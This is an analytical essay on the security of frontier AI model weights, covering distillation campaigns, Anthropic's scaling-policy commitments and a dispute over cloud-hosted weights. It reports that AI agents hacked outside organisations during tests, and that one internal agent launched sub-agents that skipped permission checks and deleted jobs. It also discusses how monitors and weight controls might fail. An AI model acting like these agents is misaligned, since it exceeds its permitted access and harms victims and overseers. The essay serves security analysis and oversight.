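Many recent accusations of Chinese "theft" concern distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. Distillation can seriously harm a developer's business, but distillers use the service as customers do, even if they lie about who they are, so a report of distillation is not evidence that anyone has got past the defences around the weights.

The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on distillation on 8 September 2026. It names six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies allege that the companies have taken billions of tokens, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Moonshot allegedly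 drew on 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

The agencies accept that AI companies also distil models for legitimate reasons, but object to the scale and the deception. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists fraudulent accounts, resellers that strip out identifying data, and a grey market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. When a provider blocked one route, the operators' systems automatically switched to another. This access was unauthorised in the sense that the provider had forbidden it, but it was access only to the model's answers.

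The advisory says that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that the government ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which the White House had made a similar accusation.

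A cap on outgoing data does little against distillation. At about four bytes per token, 5 billion tokens are about 20 gigabytes, or 1 per cent of a 2-terabyte set of weights. The developer also sends out this data on purpose, as answers to people it believes are ordinary customers. The agencies suggest that providers secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer under suspicion would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

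The campaigns do have some bearing on weight security. Brown and colleagues' scenario for smuggling weights out inside a model's answers assumes up to 200,000 fake customer accounts. The advisory makes that assumption more plausible, because it describes organisations that already run disguised accounts at a large scale and replace their routes when they lose them. The scenario also requires control of a server that holds the weights, which these organisations lack.

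The same facts are some evidence that the six companies do not have the weights of the models they distil. A company that had stolen Claude's weights could question its own copy as often as it liked, so it would have less need for millions of disguised requests. But even a company with one stolen model would have reason to go on distilling its successors. The facts are much weaker evidence that the Chinese state does not have the weights, because an intelligence service might withhold them from companies whose products could reveal the theft.

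### The agent incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI did not disclose that its models had carried it out until the following week, on 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*.

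Anthropic then reviewed the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report for Bloomberg that some of the break-ins dated from April, so Anthropic had missed them for about three months. Two of the organisations had not noticed the breaches either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

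These incidents are useful evidence about monitoring because the agents made little effort to hide. Gallagher and colleagues cite an analysis by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that OpenAI's agents ran thousands of commands, many malformed or pointless, and did not operate stealthily. Anthropic said its models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, said Anthropic found the hacks "because they started looking for them". As at Google, the records existed for months before anyone searched them for the relevant activity.

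The disclosures are much weaker evidence about whether an outside attacker could steal a model. The agents started on machines that the developers had given them, whereas an outsider would first have to break in. They were also taking part in hacking tests, where staff expect to see hacking. The same commands might set off an alarm within minutes on a server full of weights, which developers have good reason to watch more closely than a test environment. Finally, the agents were attacking other organisations. The disclosures do not describe an attempt to copy the developer's own weights, so they do not show how the controls around those weights would have performed.

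Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, called the breaches negligence. That may be a fair judgement of how the two companies supervised their tests, and poor supervision in one place is some reason to suspect it elsewhere. This is a reason to expect an intruder to last longer on a loosely watched system, but it shouldn't much change estimates of how long one would last on the most closely guarded servers.

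### What silence shows

The lack of any confirmed weight theft is evidence that none has happened, and its strength depends on how likely a theft would have been to become public. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent probability that someone has stolen a certain developer's weights, and thinks such a theft would have had a 30 per cent chance of becoming public by now. Out of 1,000 such cases, 200 would be thefts, of which 60 would be public and 140 would not. The other 800 would involve no theft and, leaving false reports aside, no news of one. That leaves 940 cases without news, and the weights have been stolen in 140 of them, so hearing nothing lowers the analyst's probability from 20 per cent to about 15.

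In general, if p is the initial probability of a theft and d the chance that a theft would have become public, the probability after silence is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The table gives the result for several starting points.

| Initial probability of theft | If 10% of thefts become public | If 30% do | If 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 15% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 41% | 9% |

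A lack of reported breaches is reassuring only in the last column. In the others, it is such weak evidence that people who disagreed about the risk beforehand will still disagree nearly as much.

A single figure for d also obscures differences between thieves. A criminal has to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and both can attract attention. An intelligence service can run a stolen model in secret for years. Suppose the 20 per cent chance of theft consists of 10 per cent for criminals or insiders, whose thefts have a 55 per cent chance of becoming public, and 10 per cent for states, whose thefts have a 5 per cent chance. The average chance of publicity is still 30 per cent, and the total still falls to 15 per cent when no theft is reported. But the criminal and insider share falls from 10 to about 5 per cent, while the state share stays at 10. The lack of public reports would then be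 evidence about the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, but almost no evidence about those SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

How long ago a theft might have happened also matters. The OpenAI intrusion became public after roughly a year and a half, and Ding's first upload after nearly two years. A theft from last month would probably still be secret, even if it would eventually come out. If a theft has a 5 per cent chance of becoming public within three months, three months of silence lowers a 20 per cent probability of theft only to about 19 per cent. The lack of news is therefore the weakest evidence against theft for the newest models, which are the most worth stealing.

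### Why a theft might stay secret

A theft becomes public only if someone notices it and someone who knows about it reveals it. The analyst's 30 per cent could be a 60 per cent chance that a theft is noticed multiplied by a 50 per cent chance that a noticed theft is revealed. The cases above give reason to doubt both steps. Google took 19 months to notice Ding's uploads, and OpenAI knew about its forum breach but told only its staff. A lab official who concludes that no theft has occurred because colleagues would have heard of it has accounted for thefts kept from the public, but not for thefts that nobody noticed.

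Companies also choose which incidents to talk about. Accusing a foreign rival of distillation makes a developer look like a victim and may win political support for restrictions on that rival, while admitting to an intrusion makes it look careless. Anthropic publicly accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against Claude, whereas the public learnt of OpenAI's forum breach from anonymous sources. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing what its agents had done, since two of the victims had noticed nothing and might never have found out, but it began to look only after OpenAI's incident had become public.

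Governments have other reasons to disclose some thefts and not others. An intelligence agency that learns of a theft by spying on the thief may keep quiet to protect its source. Prosecutors prefer cases with a defendant they can arrest and evidence they can show in open court, as they had with Ding. A remote operation by a foreign service usually offers neither. The public record therefore probably contains too many insiders and too few intelligence services, so counting published cases won't show how often each kind of theft happens. The thefts from OpenAI's forum and Google's files are two public cases of technical secrets stolen from frontier developers. Two known cases suggest a total of about four if half of all such thefts become public, and about 20 if a tenth do.

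After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents, The Straits Times reports. Such a rule would make silence more informative, but developers cannot report thefts they have not noticed. If they noticed 60 per cent of thefts and disclosed all of those, silence would lower the 20 per cent probability to about 9 per cent instead of 15. They would have to notice 90 per cent of thefts to lower it to 2 per cent.

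## What the developers report about themselves

Developers know more about their own security than anyone else, and they publish some of what they know in their safety policies. Anthropic released the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They write that only Anthropic gives a structured explanation of why it goes ahead with its models despite the remaining risks. OpenAI has named a company that tests its security by attacking its systems, but has not said what the attackers gained access to.

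Anthropic's record is therefore the best one for examining how far outsiders can rely on self-reporting. A developer can truthfully state which attackers it means to stop, which defences it has installed and what it plans to do later, even if nobody has ever measured whether an attacker could get in.

### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

Under its ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In February 2026, the standard covered models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 stayed under the baseline standard, ASL-2.

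The table compares the groups that Anthropic listed in its February 2026 Risk Report with RAND's attacker classes. Anthropic does not give a RAND level when it describes the standard, so the matches in the last column are approximate.

| Attacker | Does ASL-3 cover it? | Nearest RAND class |
|---|---|---|
| Most criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies | Yes | OC1 to OC3 |
| Employees who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Yes | A weaker version of the OC3 insider |
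| Employees who have such access, or can request it for a limited time | No | OC3 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build new attacks from zero-days | No | Between OC3 and OC4 |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No | OC4 and OC5 |

ASL-3 differs from SL3 mainly in how it treats employees with access. RAND's OC3 includes an insider who starts with significant access, so a developer that met only ASL-3 would fall short of SL3. This fits the rating of "at or just below" level 3 in the December press reports, though the reviewers may have had other reasons for it.

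The ASL-3 standard is less clear about ordinary state hacking. In one appendix Anthropic excludes state programmes that specifically target the company. In another it excludes state attackers "with capabilities like novel zero-day attack chains", but also describes the standard as protection against non-state attackers. Neither exclusion applies to a state group that tries guessed passwords on hundreds of companies, as in the intrusion into Microsoft's email, but it isn't clear that the standard covers such a group. In practice, defences that stop criminals from guessing passwords should also stop a state.

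### Ten controls and no test results

Anthropic lists ten notable controls that it expects to stop the attackers it does cover. The table arranges them by the step of an attack each should block.

| What the attacker tries | Anthropic's control |
|---|---|
| Trick an employee into logging in on a fake page | Hardware security keys that work only with the genuine site |
| Run malicious software on an employee's computer | Only software approved in advance can run |
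| Log in with stolen credentials from elsewhere | Only approved company devices can log in, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations |
| Use a hijacked account with special privileges | Cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and a second employee must approve access to weights |
| Move from a minor system to an important one | Barriers between parts of the network |
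| Copy the weights to another storage account | Cloud rules that block storage outside the company's perimeter |
| Send the weights out | A cap on outgoing data, and central monitoring for unusual activity |

These defences are sensible against a remote criminal, who would have to get past several of them. A stolen password, for example, would be of little use without an approved device and an approved location. The controls are weaker against employees, who already have both. Against them, protection depends mostly on the second approver, the data cap and the monitoring.

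The second approver may also become less careful over time. Anthropic reports this problem among staff who review commands before its coding agent runs them. Their review appeared weak even against simple attempts to disguise a harmful command, probably because almost every command was harmless and they had stopped looking closely. Requests for access to weights are presumably rarer and more serious, so staff may review them more carefully. Anthropic does not say how often a second approver refuses a request, and it redacted part of its description of this control.

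Anthropic publishes measurements for some of its other safeguards. Its February report gives results for an AI system that watches its coding agents for harmful actions. The system caught 91 per cent of 187 subtle simulated attacks, all 37 attacks in a simpler set from the UK's AI Security Institute, and 98 per cent of 46 attacks from another group of researchers. Anthropic called this an early pilot, and simulated attacks may be easier to catch than real ones. The report's section on weight security contains no comparable figure, such as how long a red team took to reach the weights or how often monitoring caught the team.

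Anthropic also writes that it has tried to align its programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. These are general frameworks for checking that a company has sound procedures and follows them. They help find neglect, but an auditor can confirm that a company reviews access rights every quarter without learning whether a skilled attacker could bypass those restrictions.

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) keeps a non-binding description from October 2024 of the security it intended for ASL-3. It planned decoys, including fake model weights that would set off an alarm if anyone touched them. It also planned sweeps of its offices for listening devices, a formal insider-threat programme, and outside red teams that would simulate insider theft and attacks through software suppliers. None of these is among the ten controls it listed in February 2026. That list covers only "notable"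 controls, and a company has good reason not to advertise its decoys. The omissions therefore don't show that Anthropic dropped these plans, but outsiders cannot tell which ones it carried out.

Earlier versions of the RSP listed specific required controls. Anthropic now considers those lists "overly rigid" and defines ASL-3 mainly by its aims. The change has some justification, because a fixed list can force a company to spend money on outdated defences. But an inspector can check fairly easily whether a required control is in place, whereas the company uses its own judgement to decide whether it is "highly protected".

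### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Anthropic narrowed the scope of ASL-3 on 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of the RSP. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude any insider who is either sophisticated or state-compromised, and calls the revision minor.

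Anthropic's February 2026 definition of a sophisticated insider depends only on access. It covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An engineer whose job includes working on those systems therefore qualifies, even without the unusual skill at stealing secrets that the term ordinarily implies.

The definition also weakens the effect of a useful reform. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access, granted for a stated reason and with approval. This would reduce the number of people who could take the weights at any given moment. But the standard also excludes people who can request temporary access, so the reform would not bring any of them back within it.

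As Greenblatt pointed out, how much this matters depends on how many people have access. Suppose each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 1 per cent with 20 such people and about 22 per cent with 500. Anthropic has not published the number of people with access, so the footnote could exclude a small risk or a large one.

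The exclusion may also affect protection against outsiders. Criminals often begin by taking over an employee's computer or account, which lets them do much of what the employee can do. If one engineer could take the weights alone, a criminal who hijacked that engineer's computer might be able to do so too. Hardware keys, approved devices and a second approver all make this harder, but a company that is poorly protected against its own engineers still cannot easily protect itself against everyone who might impersonate them.

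Greenblatt also thought the change suggested that Anthropic had not been complying with the earlier wording. The timing gives this some support, because Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect later the same month, and a company that could already stop these insiders would have had little reason to exclude them just beforehand. There are more charitable explanations. For example, Anthropic's lawyers or engineers may have decided that the old wording covered more people than its drafters intended. There may also have been no breach, if the old wording was not yet binding for any model. Even then, Anthropic would have weakened the requirement shortly before it had to meet it, and an outsider who read only that the company had met ASL-3 would not have known about the change.

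### Protection against states becomes a recommendation

The old RSP also named a higher tier, the ASL-4 Security Standard, for more capable models. Anthropic never defined it clearly, but Williams and Freund equate it with RAND's SL4, which would protect the weights from state-level attackers. Readers of the policy could therefore expect Anthropic to defend against states once its models became dangerous enough, or else to pause.

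Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that expectation. SL4 is now one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company will "strive to advance" but does not promise to follow alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes approvingly that the recommended protection covers insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic's unconditional commitment is to keep at least ASL-3 protection for models that pass its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, still opens with the industry recommendations.

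Anthropic's main reason is that the risk depends on what every frontier developer does. If it alone slowed down to build defences that could withstand states, it argues, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its other reason is that the old policy gave it a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken, and wrote that higher security, such as SL5, was not currently possible.

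The point about incentives already applied in practice. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of misaligned models, but not SL4. Still, the company was making subjective calls about thresholds with expensive consequences, and had said that these calls were more subjective than it would like.

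Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its defences if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic would still have had to invoke the footnote and argue for an exemption from state-level security. Under the rewritten policy, it can stay at ASL-3 without an exemption, though it must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it is going ahead with its models. It will adopt stronger protection only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

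They were rather negative about the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it would not follow, and they note that Anthropic did not remove any existing protection. But they do not accept that Anthropic had gone as far as it could alone. It could, for example, have committed to minimum staffing or spending for its security goals. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should push harder for regulation. And they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

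Anthropic added a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. This could work well for safeguards that customers can see, but it is likely to do much less for weight security. Developers do not publish their security levels, and Anthropic has no right to inspect a rival's data centre, so a competitor could reach SL4 without Anthropic having the evidence needed to trigger the promise.

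In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's next risk report, thezvi (2026) writes that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects the company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing one. On that view, a security commitment is a fair guide to what a developer currently thinks is important, but a poor one to what it will do when keeping the commitment becomes burdensome.

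### The admission of August 2026

The second report under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, appeared on 14 August and covered events up to mid-July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic repeated that ASL-3 protects against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, and that sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day chains are outside its scope. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar of stopping those attackers. Gupta's Hindustan Times account of the December press report, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, adds that Anthropic said it was investing in stronger safeguards.

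In February Anthropic had already written that defending against such attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In its August report, it extended the claim to the whole industry and explained why it expected the problem to get worse.

One reason is that developers keep adding computing power from different providers, some with less mature security than others, and each new site gives attackers another place to attack. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, already ran on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on Anthropic's own service. People disagree about whether the providers' own staff count as insiders. Anthropic also expects AI to strengthen attackers faster than companies can improve their defences. This is plausible after a year in which AI agents learnt to break into a network that the UK government had expected to withstand them, although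 no defenders were watching it.

Anthropic's remaining reason is that stealing a model's weights becomes relatively more attractive as a developer checks its customers more strictly and makes distillation harder. These measures close off easier ways to get at the model's abilities. This applies most to models that the developer never releases, since a rival can't distil a model it can't query and would have to break in or recruit an insider. The August report describes one such model, called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. The argument is less relevant to companies, since one that can run thousands of fake accounts may have no idea how to steal weights from a data centre. It is more relevant to states, which can do both.

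### Why an admission counts for more than an assurance

In response to the December press report, Anthropic said that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that this work required continued cooperation between companies and governments. Almost any developer could say this, whatever the state of its defences, so outsiders learn very little from it. They learn more from the August admission because a company would be much less likely to make it if it were false.

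Suppose an outsider begins by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer could keep out a leading intelligence agency. Suppose also that a developer that could do so would have a 2 per cent chance of publicly denying it, and one that could not would have a 40 per cent chance of admitting the fact. After the admission, the probability that the developer could keep the agency out falls to

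0.02 / (0.02 + 0.40)

or about 5 per cent. A boast of "significant investments" that both kinds of developer would make equally often leaves the probability at 50.

But Anthropic also had something to gain from the August statement. It had just dropped an expected commitment to state-level security, saying no company could manage it alone, and it wanted governments to help. That gave it some reason to emphasise how hard the problem is. If the 2 per cent in the example were really 10 per cent, the result would be 20 per cent instead of 5. The admission would still be strong evidence, but weaker than a statement that could only hurt the company.

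This caution applies much more to the claim that no other developer meets the bar. That claim makes Anthropic look no worse than its competitors, and Anthropic cannot inspect their systems. Anthropic probably does have relevant knowledge, because security staff change jobs and the companies share suppliers and some information about threats. The claim is also easy to believe, given how demanding RAND's higher levels are. But it is an informed opinion about OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, whereas the statement about Anthropic's own defences comes from people who can examine them.

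### What Anthropic had not noticed

A company's honest account of itself can also be wrong. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking dangerous biological requests were off for all traffic from the outside contractors who rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges in that period. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught, so nothing drew attention to the gap. Anthropic published its February report, which described these filters, during the same period. A later search of the stored conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse.

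That failure involved a safeguard against misuse rather than weight security, but the company's statements about the ten weight controls likewise describe what it believes is running. Anthropic could sincerely believe that its storage rules covered every copy of the weights even if one account had a forgotten exemption.

Another incident took place closer to the company's important systems, on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task there. Following outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record. If the agent had copied files instead, nothing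 would have gone missing, and staff might not have noticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its offline monitoring still does not cover all staff or all use of sensitive machines.

Anthropic responded much faster in a third case. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not reach any weights, and Anthropic presumably watches its weight servers far more closely than a contractor's platform. But the two weeks of access matter more for weight security than the 90-minute response, because a cap on outgoing data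 only gives the company more time to notice a theft.

Anthropic's openness about this counts in its favour. Thezvi, who was at first sceptical of the reports, writes that the company revealed a good deal of alarming information it did not have to disclose. He adds that this assumes it is not silently leaving out the worst. He also asks whether Anthropic would notice other failures, given how late it discovered that its models had broken into three organisations.

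Outside testers have found some of these failures. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them. Since April 2026 the RSP has also allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, to request an outside review of a whole risk report. According to thezvi, the trust did not request one for August.

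## A dispute over Claude's weights at cloud providers

Much of Claude runs on computers that Anthropic does not own, so the company's promises about the weights depend partly on people it does not employ. This led to a public argument on LessWrong in November 2025, when Oliver Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) accused the company of breaking its own policy and two Anthropic employees replied. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had sent Anthropic a similar text one to two months earlier. He published the post on the day the company announced that Microsoft would also host Claude.

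### Habryka's argument

Habryka starts from the premise that a developer's weights can be no more secure than the companies that store copies of them. He then argues in four steps:

1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.
2. Copies of the weights sit in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
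3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give its espionage team almost unlimited physical access to a machine that holds the weights.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

If all four are true, Anthropic was violating the policy then in force, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

Habryka considered one objection to the first step, that the three companies could count among the ten or so highly capable non-state groups that the policy excluded. He replied that this theft would need neither a state's backing nor a zero-day, and that if Amazon and Google were on the list, it would be hard to keep the list to ten. This reply is weaker than he suggests, because the exclusion depends on what a group can do, not on what a particular theft requires, and three of the world's largest technology companies are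 natural candidates for such a list. But Anthropic's staff did not use this defence and relied instead on the exclusion of insiders.

He inferred the second step from the many regions in which the three companies sell Claude. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because a provider can accept a request in one region and process it in another. For the third step, he suggested that a team could make small changes to the access logs, or redirect the traffic that sets up a new server so that the weights arrive on a different machine. He doubted that Anthropic had cameras in these buildings or tamper-proof logs. Even if it did, he thought Anthropic could hardly verify the provider's claims about where the servers and cameras were.

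Habryka did not think Anthropic had been especially reckless, and he was not sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world. One commenter in the thread suggested that developers might race less if competitors could steal the result of a $100 billion training run, and that other countries could inspect a stolen model for dangers to themselves, but called this a terrible substitute for proper audits. Habryka himself was concerned about whether the policy meant anything. He had long thought it was of little use for predicting what Anthropic would do, and he wanted other people to stop relying on it.

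### Two answers from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that "we do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments". He said the company had made no exceptions for cloud providers, and that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

Habryka took this to mean that no provider could extract the weights even if its own executives wanted to, and asked Clinton by email whether that was right. Habryka says Clinton replied briefly that the policy change of 14 May 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. Clinton also made some comments off the record.

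The two replies are consistent, but together they make a much weaker claim than the first seems to make alone. If the standard excludes the people Habryka was worried about, Anthropic can apply it in full at every site without protecting the weights from them. A reader who saw only the public comment could easily have missed this.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said directly that the scenario was out of scope because of the May change. He also found it implausible, since he did not think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. At AI's current level of capability, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, so he thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough.

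Karnofsky's doubts about motive are relevant to how much danger the weights were in, but much less so to whether Anthropic was keeping its promise. The company had named classes of attacker it would be highly protected against, and had not limited these to attackers who were likely to try. Conversely, if the provider's people count as insiders, Anthropic kept its promise even if they could easily take the weights.

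### Who counts as an insider

Version 2.2 already defined a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights", but it did not define "insider". Three readings of the term emerged during the exchange, and the same people would be classified differently depending on which one is used.

| Reading | Anthropic engineer authorised to use the weights | Provider's technician who can reach the server but has no authorisation | Provider's executive with no authorisation |
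|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who work at Anthropic are insiders (Habryka) | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
| Anyone with access to the systems is a sophisticated insider, whoever employs them (Habryka's first understanding of Anthropic's reply) | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights is a sophisticated insider, whoever employs them (Karnofsky's later explanation) | Excluded | Covered | Covered |

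Habryka estimated that the second reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the readers he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed the larger figure but gave none of his own. He did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and he expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber the outsiders who met the definition.

The two men were partly counting different things. Habryka pointed to the sentence that decided who the policy covered, which referred to access to *systems*, and noted that many people can reach a server without permission to read what is on it. Karnofsky, who would lead the policy's next rewrite, then explained that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights, and that "even after asking around" he did not know why the policy referred to systems instead.

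If each excluded person again has a 1 in 2,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is about 4 per cent with 75 people and 71 per cent with 2,500. Most provider staff would find a theft harder than an Anthropic engineer would, so these figures overstate the difference in successful thefts, but the gap is still too wide for readers to have to guess how many people are excluded.

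The wording of the policy gives Habryka some support. Anthropic listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered, which suggests that it meant its own staff by "insiders". It also dealt with outside sites separately, promising to document how models would meet the criteria even in a partner's environment. But Anthropic didn't specify in that promise who counts as an insider at a partner's site.

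General usage is less helpful to Habryka. Karnofsky cited a definition by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which he thought supported his own reading. Another commenter searched RAND's 2024 study and found one phrase that gave company employees as only an example of insiders, though almost everywhere else RAND mentioned only employees. Habryka answered that he had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in security, and that nobody outside Anthropic had found Karnofsky's reading natural. This is modest evidence, because they were people he happened to know. He also quoted AI output that supported his reading, which adds little because it was based on the same text. He estimated a 75 per cent chance that a neutral judge would side with him.

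He also argued that Karnofsky's category led to absurd results. If a rival's chief executive could count as a sophisticated insider, Anthropic could send that person the unencrypted weights in return for a promise not to use them, and still comply with its policy. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could consider a theft a security incident even if it was out of the policy's scope. This addresses how Anthropic would react to a theft, but it does not make it easier to tell what the policy promised.

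Anthropic could have clarified what it meant by "insider" without revealing any secrets. Habryka preferred an explicit exception for major computing providers, but also suggested a different word for the excluded group, or at least a definition of "insider". But only Anthropic and its providers know how many people have access, and they might not agree on the number, because a provider knows who can enter a building while Anthropic knows whom it has authorised.

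### The Nitro System and its review

Karnofsky's explanation made the technical question much more important, because if unauthorised staff at a provider are covered, Anthropic has to be highly protected against them. In a later comment he wrote that his impression was that it was, even against staff who could physically reach the machines, but that the decision was not his and he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic was so well protected, and neither of them had a way to take the argument further.

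Another commenter gave the most specific technical defence, based on the Nitro System of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The commenter wrote that no AWS employee, however senior, had any mechanism for reading a customer's data, and that Habryka had confused being physically near a machine with having access to it. AWS describes Nitro as a combination of purpose-built servers, data processors and firmware that underlies all the virtual servers it has introduced since early 2018. Nitro cards handle a server's storage and network traffic separately from the main processor, a security chip checks the software at start-up, and a deliberately small hypervisor isolates customers from one another.

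As evidence, the commenter cited a review that AWS had commissioned in late 2022 from NCC Group, a British security consultancy. Liguori announced the result for AWS in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, quoting the finding of "no gaps in the Nitro System" that would undermine the company's claims. The seven claims were that AWS staff cannot log in to a server, use the administrative interfaces to reach customers' content, or read encrypted storage or encrypted network traffic; that every use of those interfaces requires authorisation and leaves a record; and that the servers run only tested and signed software.

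Redford and Kuan (2023) concluded in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the review, that the design fully supported all seven security claims. They also described what they had and had not examined.

| Subject | Did the review cover it? |
|---|---|
| Administrative interfaces and the staff who may use them | Yes, the design |
| How AWS writes, approves and distributes Nitro software | Yes, the design |
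| Whether the design leaves any other way in | Yes |
| Nitro cards, their firmware and the hypervisor | No |
| Buildings and physical security controls | No |
| Resistance to a physical attack | No |
| Hands-on tests, or checks that the system matches its design | No |

Redford and Kuan worked mainly from interviews with AWS engineers, including the lead developer, and documents AWS provided. They did not guarantee that this information was accurate or that AWS had built the system as described. They would have rejected a claim only if the design itself failed to support it. Their findings apply only to early 2023, more than two years before the argument about Claude.

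The review is good evidence against a simple version of the threat, where a curious or corrupt administrator logs in and copies a customer's files. By design, administrators cannot log in, have no emergency override and cannot avoid leaving a record. But Habryka's scenario depends on physical access, which the review did not cover. Liguori's announcement does not mention this exclusion and refers readers to the full report for the review's scope, so the commenter may not have known about it.

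The review also applies less well to a theft ordered by a company's leadership. Redford and Kuan relied partly on incentives, arguing that AWS has no business reason to let its staff see customers' data and good reasons not to. Habryka's scenario begins when an executive decides that those incentives no longer apply. Rules that require several people to approve new software can stop one dishonest developer, but they are less reassuring if the company tells all of those people to approve it. Even then, the rules would raise the chance of discovery, because each person added to the plot could refuse or report it.

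Other public evidence on physical attacks favours Habryka. He cited the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on confidential computing as a sign that ordinary data centres did not yet meet the conditions it set out. Anthropic's design also left physical security to its cloud providers for the time being. A few weeks before Habryka's post, researchers had published the TEE.fail attack on server hardware, but they did not test Nitro, so their work does not show that the attack would succeed at Amazon. None of the seven claims mentions AI accelerators, the chips that hold the weights while a model runs.

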